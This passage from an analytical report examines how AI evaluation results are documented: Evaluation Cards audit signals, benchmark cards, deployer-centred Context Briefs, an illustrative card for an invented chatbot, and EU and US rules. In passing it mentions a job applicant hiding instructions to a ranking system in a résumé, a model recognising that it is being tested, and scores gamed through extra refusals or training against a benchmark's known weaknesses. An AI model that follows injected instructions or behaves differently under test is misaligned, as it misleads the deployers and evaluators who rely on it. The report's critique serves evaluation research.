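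The path also separates averages from their parts. One record from Stanford's HELM suite gives GPT-4o a mean score of 0.634 over five benchmarks. The site stores the five results separately, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and keeps the mean out of its leaderboards. If the chatbot company submitted its results this way, "everyday prompts" and "hostile prompts" would be separate subsets, and a reader could see the 11%. But the path describes only the test, so it doesn't help a buyer decide whether a tenth of their customers will be hostile.

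### What the audit counted

The site computes four signals for the published results. Reuel and colleagues used them to audit 101,955 results for 5,816 models.

| Signal | What the site checks | Audit result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) and the maximum answer length, plus three more settings for agents | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one setting |
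| Completeness | How many of 28 fields have an entry | The median benchmark scores 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and whether anyone else did | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have one reporter |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same combination differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 groups with several reporters do (51.9%) |

A result with a missing setting is hard to repeat, but the audit can't show who left the setting out. In 180 cases, both the model's developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none. This could be because developers never publish these settings, or because the software that copies their results doesn't collect them.

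The reproducibility check is also easy to pass. The chatbot company could publish its temperature and maximum answer length, keep all 1,000 prompts secret and receive no warning. EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* (2026), a guide from the group behind the site, treats a low reproducibility score as a sign of undisclosed prompts, random seeds or code, among other things, but the formula in the paper checks none of those three for an ordinary benchmark.

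The 10.7% median is the least informative of the headline figures. It equals three fields out of 28, which seems to be the score of any benchmark without an automatically generated card on the site. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark had none. If the coalition generated cards for another 107 benchmarks, and these also scored 93%, the median would rise from 10.7% to 93% even if benchmark developers documented nothing more. The median therefore mostly reflects how many cards the software had produced. Reuel and colleagues present it as evidence that benchmark documentation is thin, but it doesn't show that, though Bean and colleagues' survey suggests that documentation may well be thin.

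The finding that 98.2% of pairs have only one reporter is more useful, though it excludes results that nobody added to the repository. A single report can be correct, but readers have nothing to compare it with. Only the 180 pairs mentioned above, about 0.4% of the total, have results from both the developer and an outsider. Developer-only reporting was rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for agent benchmarks (15.1%), but this may not hold for safety tests that a company runs privately and describes only in its own reports.

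When several organisations do report, the paper gives two rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%, and calls them equivalent, but they have different denominators. The 7.2% is a share of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter. The 51.9% is a share of the 181 groups in which different organisations scored the same metric, so their scores could be compared. At least 700 of the 900 pairs can't have such a group, so nobody could have found a disagreement in them.

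Some of those disagreements may come from treating different models, benchmarks or metrics as the same one. Software matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and does the same for benchmarks and metrics. In a check of sampled names, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. In one of the paper's examples of disagreement, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The paper reports 6 models with conflicting MMLU-Pro scores in its text, but its screenshot of the site shows 82 out of 172.

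The 5% threshold works poorly for safety scores. If an outside evaluator found that the chatbot gave harmful answers to 6% of the prompts, three times the company's 2%, the 4-point gap would not trigger a warning. On a small test, chance alone can trigger one. If two teams each ask the same model 100 random questions from a pool, and the model can answer half of the pool, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores sampling error, and suggest that different metrics may need different thresholds.

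The totals vary too. The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results instead of 101,955, and the *Quickstart* guide lists 632 benchmarks in 57 families, compared with 635 in 62 in the paper. Updates to the data could explain these small differences. An appendix also starts with 555 benchmark entries, merges the duplicates and ends up with 635, which is harder to explain. The site has since grown to 134,652 combinations, of which 78% lack at least one setup detail, according to its home page, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*. The fall from 96.5% is not clear evidence of better reporting, because the site appears to check a different list of details from the paper's.

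### Filled in or true

Three of the signals depend mainly on whether a record contains an entry, and only comparability uses the scores themselves. The completeness signal counts most fields as filled if they contain anything. The designers' examples show that an entry can be useless or wrong and still count.

Sokol and colleagues' card for BBQ lists "Deploying models without addressing biases" as an out-of-scope use, which is sensible advice about models but not a use of the benchmark. Because BBQ consists of questions and answers, an entry such as "predicting bias in hiring decisions" would tell an employer more. In Gipiškis and Kurasova's example card, the metric is the area under the curve of the model's confidence. This area is smaller when confidence falls faster, so a good explanation should have a low score, but the card's entries on gaming and known failures treat a high score as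 good. "High" may be loose wording, but a reader who took the card literally would rank explanations backwards. The form has no field for stating whether higher or lower scores are better.

Generating cards automatically introduces new errors. *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes software that collects a benchmark's catalogue entry, its page on the sharing site Hugging Face and its research paper, then uses a language model to write the card from them. A second program splits the card into small statements and scores each one from 0 (the sources contradict it) to 1 (the sources support it). A language model or a person then corrects the statements with low scores.

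This check can catch invented statements but not omissions. Hofmann and colleagues describe a benchmark mostly in English and Spanish, with a few questions that concern Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check. A false statement that the software had copied faithfully from the benchmark's own paper would also pass. Gipiškis and Kurasova would let language models draft only factual entries, such as a metric's name, and have the author write its known failures and the ways to game it. On the site's cards, a language model writes the limitations as well.

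Reuel and colleagues accept much of this criticism in advance. They say that completeness measures how fully an evaluation is documented, not how rigorous it is, and they give no grades or pass marks. They also warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of quality, and admit that they can't fully prevent this. They aim to make gaps visible and let readers judge. This is reasonable, because a regulator who sees that nobody has recorded how a model was prompted can ask the developer, and no website could verify a hundred thousand results.

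But readers can see a gap only if the site has a field for it. Because Reuel and colleagues chose items that developers already tend to publish, the conditions that developers most often neglect have no field, and their absence is invisible. A jailbreaking benchmark without a threat model can still score 93%. (It is unclear whether its limitations would count, since the paper's main text includes them in the completeness score and an appendix excludes them.)

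The site could easily fix this by adding empty fields for the threat model and the target population. It already has two fields that are empty for every benchmark, one for maintenance status and one for a link to a plan published before the test. The new fields would lower the best score from 26 out of 28 to 26 out of 30, or 87%, and every reader would see what was missing. Under the project's rules, anyone can propose such a change, which then goes through 21 days of public comment.

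### Starting from the deployer

A benchmark's developers can't describe the customers of a company they don't know about, even on a detailed form. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) therefore starts with the organisation that will use the system. Evaluators use interviews, workshops and documents to learn the concerns of people who will approve the system, work with it or be affected by it. They turn these concerns into named constructs and list observable signs of each. The resulting document, a Context Brief, also identifies which questions evaluators can answer from the model's outputs and which require observing people at work.

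The example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI system to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about each candidate.

| Concern at the rail operator | Construct |
|---|---|
| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity |
| Do employees rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability |
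| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity |

None of these is a property of the model alone. A recruiter with too many applications might read only those at the top of the list, so the order could matter more than the scores. Holmes and colleagues would record this as a linking mechanism, a plausible route from the system's output to an outcome that people care about. A benchmark card for the underlying model would not prompt the operator to look for it.

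Like Lin and colleagues' evaluation contract, the approach starts from what someone needs to know rather than from the data at hand. It takes much more work than a benchmark card, because every deployment needs its own brief, whereas thousands of people can read the same card. Holmes and colleagues allow language models to summarise documents and to replace some consultation when people are unavailable, but they expect that informal workarounds and time pressure will usually come to light only in conversation with staff. The brief does not specify metrics, so two evaluators could agree that over-reliance matters and still measure it in ways that give opposite answers.

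Threat models are particularly difficult for this approach because the participants are people who adopt, use or oversee the system, or who live with its effects. An applicant who plans to hide instructions to the ranking system in a résumé won't volunteer to take part, so the operator's security staff would have to represent the attacker.

### A card for the invented chatbot

The chatbot company could combine the two approaches by taking the card's claim from the people who will rely on the score and the card's headings from the longer checklist. An honest card might look like this.

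| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | The judge marked 20 of 1,000 answers as harmful (2%) |
| Construct | Answers that would expose someone who acted on them to a serious risk of injury, crime or financial loss. Needless refusals do not count |
| Population | 900 everyday prompts (1% harmful) and 100 hostile ones (11% harmful), all typed in English by staff |
| Deployment context | The March version of the model, one question at a time, with no web search, memory or filter |
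| Threat model | A member of the public who sends one hostile request and gives up if the chatbot refuses |
| Judge | A language model that caught 180 of 200 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 harmless ones |
| Recognition of the test | Not measured |
| Ways to game the score | Refuse more requests |
| Unsupported uses | Crisis lines, medical services, comparison with other companies' scores |
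| Expiry | A new model version, a new tool, or hostile prompts above 20% of traffic |

The expiry entry follows from the rates in the population entry. If the company accepts at most 3% harmful answers, and the rates for the two kinds of prompt stay the same, the average reaches that limit when 20% of prompts are hostile (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%). The company can check every week whether hostile prompts have reached 20% of its traffic, without running a new test.

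Readers could now easily anticipate several of the failures described earlier. A buyer with few hostile customers can reweight the two rates. Someone who wants to add web search knows that the test didn't cover it. A forum that expects persistent attackers can see that the 11% comes from single attempts and is weak evidence about repeated ones. A statistician can use the judge's error rates to correct the 2% to about 1.1%, with a wide margin of error. A buyer might reasonably conclude that the company should have tested more prompts and labelled more answers before announcing its results.

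Readers of the card would miss other failures even if every entry were honestly reported. Suppose another 15 answers recommended a wrong dose of medicine and the judge missed all of them. If the 200 harmful answers used to check the judge included no wrong doses, the card would still show that it catches 90% of harmful answers, and the true harm rate would be higher than the announced 2%. The entry "not measured" for whether the model recognized the test is better than leaving the entry out, but readers can't tell from it whether customers will see more harm or less. A TRACE audit could replace it with an estimate. The card also doesn't show whether anyone who received a harmful answer acted on it.

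An entry can also be false without the company knowing. For example, if an engineer left a filter on during the test and it blocked half of the harmful answers, the company would still report on the card that there was no filter. A buyer who used the model without one would then get about 22 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, instead of the 11 implied by the corrected rate.

The website's signals would reflect little of this. The reproducibility warning would disappear once the temperature and maximum answer length were on record. The provenance signal would correctly show that only the company had reported the score. The threat model could not affect the completeness score, because the site has no field for it, and replacing the unsupported uses with the word "none" would leave the score unchanged. Someone would have to run the 1,000 prompts again on the model as sold to find the filter,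 and a pharmacist would have to read the answers to find the wrong doses.

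## Whether documentation is used and what rules require

An honest card would let a buyer adjust the chatbot's 2% figure for their own customers. That helps only if buyers read the card and decide differently because of it. Researchers have put much more work into designing the forms than into checking whether buyers do this.

### What readers asked for

Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical and policy staff between February and April 2026 for their Evaluation Cards website. They included evaluators at start-ups, government testers and the policy head of a non-profit. The paper reports 12 interviewees in its main text and 10 in its abstract. Twelve is probably right, because the table of participants has 12 rows.

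Nearly all the technical participants wanted enough detail to rerun a test. Everyone in a policy role wanted to know who had reported a score and to see plain conclusions, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. Both groups worried about comparing scores from different setups. Neither group's recurring concerns included whether the tested population or attackers resembled the ones the reader cared about, although policy readers wanted enough documentation to interpret a score for a decision.

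Participants generally liked the site, and one said it was better than the other ways of reviewing results. But the researchers recruited people through their own networks and acknowledge that they may have missed critical views. The interviews also did not compare decisions made with and without the site.

Sokol and colleagues ran two small studies of their benchmark cards. In the first, ten people who had evaluated models, six of them PhD students, described how they choose benchmarks and then looked at an example card. Most expected such cards to help them choose and understand benchmarks. They most often asked for a sample question and answer, which the card has no field for. A sample can expose problems that are missing from a summary. For example, anyone who saw the item about Norwegian salmon would doubt that it tests racial bias, whatever goal the card stated for the benchmark.

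In the second study, benchmark authors checked cards that a language model had drafted from their papers. Of the 25 who replied, only a minority of 10 found everything correct or asked only for minor clarifications, though Sokol and colleagues conclude that authors largely confirmed the cards' accuracy. Common corrections concerned dataset size, the scoring method and whether people or models had labelled the data. The users in the first study could not have spotted such errors from the card alone, so their approval of the form is weak evidence that it would improve their decisions.

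### Copied warnings

Model cards have been around for longer, and audits show that most don't mention risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 450,000 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and found that only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those were identical. Hofmann and colleagues repeat this result.

About 64,000 of the cards mentioned risks, but 96% of these had copied their text from an initial set of 2,672. Each distinct risk section therefore appeared on about 24 cards on average, and about 0.6% of all the cards had an original one. Another 300,000 models on the site had no card.

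Copying a section of the original model's documentation is sometimes reasonable, because a modified version of a popular model often inherits its biases. But retraining a general model to answer medical questions changes who will use it and which mistakes are dangerous, and a copied section does not reflect those changes.

Even an original section may contain nothing useful. Rao and colleagues looked for individual risks in the 267 most downloaded of the 2,672 cards and found them in only 215.

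An earlier audit, which they cite, covered 32,000 cards and found a section on risks and limitations in 17% of them, but in 39% of the 100 most downloaded. Buyers who choose popular models will therefore see more warnings than the 14% implies. Mentioning risk is also an easy standard to meet, since a card that warns of "possible bias" counts even if it doesn't say which groups were compared.

### A choice between two models

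Rao and colleagues then tested whether a better document changes what readers do. Their software drafts a risk report for a model from the cards of similar models and records of real incidents. In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts, then did the same for a second pair.

Participants first chose a model from each pair based on short descriptions. They then read about a related incident, such as a transcription model inventing violent language, and a document on each model's risks, and could change their choice. The documents were the risk sections of ordinary model cards for one pair and the new reports for the other.

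Three of the paper's authors scored the participants' written explanations for the number of risks and remedies mentioned and the quality of the argument. Developers and designers wrote significantly better explanations with the new reports. The improvement among media professionals could be due to chance. The scoring favoured the new reports because they list remedies for each risk, so a participant could gain marks by repeating them.

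Most people changed their choice of model. Among developers, 82% did so with the new reports and 76% with the ordinary cards, a difference of about two people. Everyone had also just read about an incident, so the experiment can't show how much either document contributed. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading. Rao and colleagues report a bigger fall with the new reports, but the difference from the ordinary cards was not statistically significant.

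The experiment could not show whether people chose better, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no correct choice between them. Participants also had no test scores to interpret. So none of these studies tested whether a card helps readers draw the right conclusion from a score.

Such a test would be inexpensive. Researchers could show one group "2% harmful" alone and another group the full card, then ask both which of several claims the result supports. The result does not support using the chatbot with web search in a clinic, for example. If 40% of people answered correctly without the card and 60% with it, a study with about 97 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

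Guidance for readers needs testing too. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* sensibly advises treating a developer's safety score as a claim, not an audited fact. But it says the site's completeness signal shows whether anyone evaluated the relevant risk areas, when the signal only counts filled-in documentation fields. A policymaker relying on the guide could see 93% beside a well-documented mathematics benchmark and conclude that the model had undergone nearly all the safety tests it needed.

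### Objections to the forms

The most practical objection is the amount of work documentation takes. Hofmann and colleagues call writing benchmark cards by hand a significant barrier to adoption, and Reuel and colleagues add that new forms make teams repeat work they have already done for model cards. Extracting the entries with software, as both groups do, reduces the work of reorganising what developers have written, but it can't recover what they never recorded, such as how many times the chatbot company's testers tried each hostile request, if the company kept no note of it.

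Rao and colleagues' software fills gaps in a model's documentation by suggesting risks listed for similar models. When it drew on ten similar model cards, it found about 75% of the risks that a model's developers had listed, but only about 20% of its suggestions were on the developers' lists. In a check of ten popular models, most of the suggested risks were relevant, so many of the extra ones were probably real omissions. But each suggestion is a guess based on other models, and developers who accepted them without testing would produce boilerplate that looks specific to their model.

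Someone also has to keep the cards up to date. Sokol and colleagues rely on contributions to a public repository and concede that these may not continue. They also worry that a detailed list of a benchmark's limitations could help people game it. Their remedy is to alert a benchmark's owners when someone edits its card and to review the changes. That would catch tampering, but it wouldn't stop a developer from reading the card and training a model to exploit the weaknesses it describes.

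Mandatory fields would prevent blanks but might lead to more boilerplate. A required heading such as "limitations" is easy to fill with a sentence that fits any model. A specific question such as "How many attempts did the attacker have at each goal?" is harder to answer with stock text, and an outsider with the test logs can check the answer.

Disclosure can also protect the developer more than the reader. The chatbot company could list medical services as an unsupported use, keep selling to clinics, and point to the card when a patient receives a wrong dose. Independent reporting partly addresses this problem, because the company no longer controls the only account of its product. Such reporting is rare overall but feasible for well-known tests. Of 401 models with results on MMLU-Pro, 166 had results from at least two organisations. But a second organisation that runs the same questions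 checks only the score, not whether the score supports a clinic's use of the model.

When disclosure is voluntary, a developer may do better by disclosing less. The Evaluation Cards site's only penalty for missing entries is to display them as missing. A company that publishes its 11% failure rate on hostile prompts will look worse than a rival that publishes only an average of 2%, even if the rival fails on more hostile prompts. Readers could cancel this advantage by assuming the worst about anything undisclosed. The EvalEval Coalition guide takes a similar approach, treating an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer intentionally did not make. On the Evaluation Cards site, however, a blank may only mean that the software failed to copy the detail. A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage of withholding results more directly.

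### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that ranks job applicants, to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure that accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

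For the rail operator's hiring system, this would cover much of what a card should contain. For instance, the supplier would have to warn the operator if it knew that accuracy fell for applicants who write in a second language. The Act does not require a threat model as researchers define it, with an attacker's access and number of attempts, and naming a metric does not justify its use.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment adopted that year postponed them. The rules for uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

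The delay happened partly because technical standards were missing. These standards are meant to make the Act's general wording specific enough to test. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Until the others are published, providers have little official guidance on which metric to report or how to test it.

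Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also considers the amendment mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to delay. The cost objection to voluntary cards therefore returns in law, but a company can't decline to complete the documentation once the duty applies.

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. Under the code, evaluations of models that could pose the most serious risks should have both external validity and internal validity, the latter meaning that the test itself is free of errors that would undermine its result. Evaluators should also match the abilities of realistic attackers and test the model with the tools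 it will have in use.

On paper, the code therefore addresses the deployment context and threat model more directly than the high-risk rules do, but it carries less legal weight than a standard. The European Commission presents it as a comparable tool for compliance, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models. Developers also send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but need not publish them in full, so a company building a product on a model may never see the conditions under which the model was tested.

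### American guidance

The main US federal texts are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, still linked to the draft in a best-practice document it published in July.

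The three parts of AI 800-2 cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, it recommends relating external validity to real-world use, reporting uncertainty and qualifying claims so that they do not overgeneralise. It deals only with automated benchmarks and concentrates on what models can do, so it gives less guidance on attackers. The NAAIMES document excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, which is the step where a reader turns "2% harmful" into a judgment about safety.

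Two later NIST drafts go further on specific topics. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Like Holmes and colleagues' Context Brief, it starts with the user's needs, so it should help most with the construct and the deployment context. Comments on it closed on 6 October. On 24 November, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a system gives its user.

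The White House has its own testing framework, but outsiders can't assess it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had finalised it by 3 August without disclosing the document or its metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information about it and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a developer announces that its model passed these tests, readers won't be able to tell which population, setting, attackers or definition of harm the result covers.

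The next table compares the texts whose contents are public and that deal most directly with reporting test conditions.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code for general-purpose models | NIST draft AI 800-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Voluntary, with the underlying legal duties in force | Voluntary draft |
| Population | Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Only through external validity | Only through external validity |
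| Deployment context | Intended purpose and foreseeable circumstances | Expected use, including tools | Relation to real-world use |
| Threat model | Foreseeable misuse, but not the attacker's effort | Abilities of realistic attackers | Little, because of the focus on capabilities |
| Construct | Names the metrics without having to justify them | Named serious risks, which developers turn into tests | Objectives first, then benchmarks that suit them |

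The construct is the easiest condition to satisfy on paper. The hospital algorithm, for example, predicted cost in place of need. Under rules like the Act's, its developer could have accurately stated its metric, its results for each group and its intended purpose without revealing the bias.
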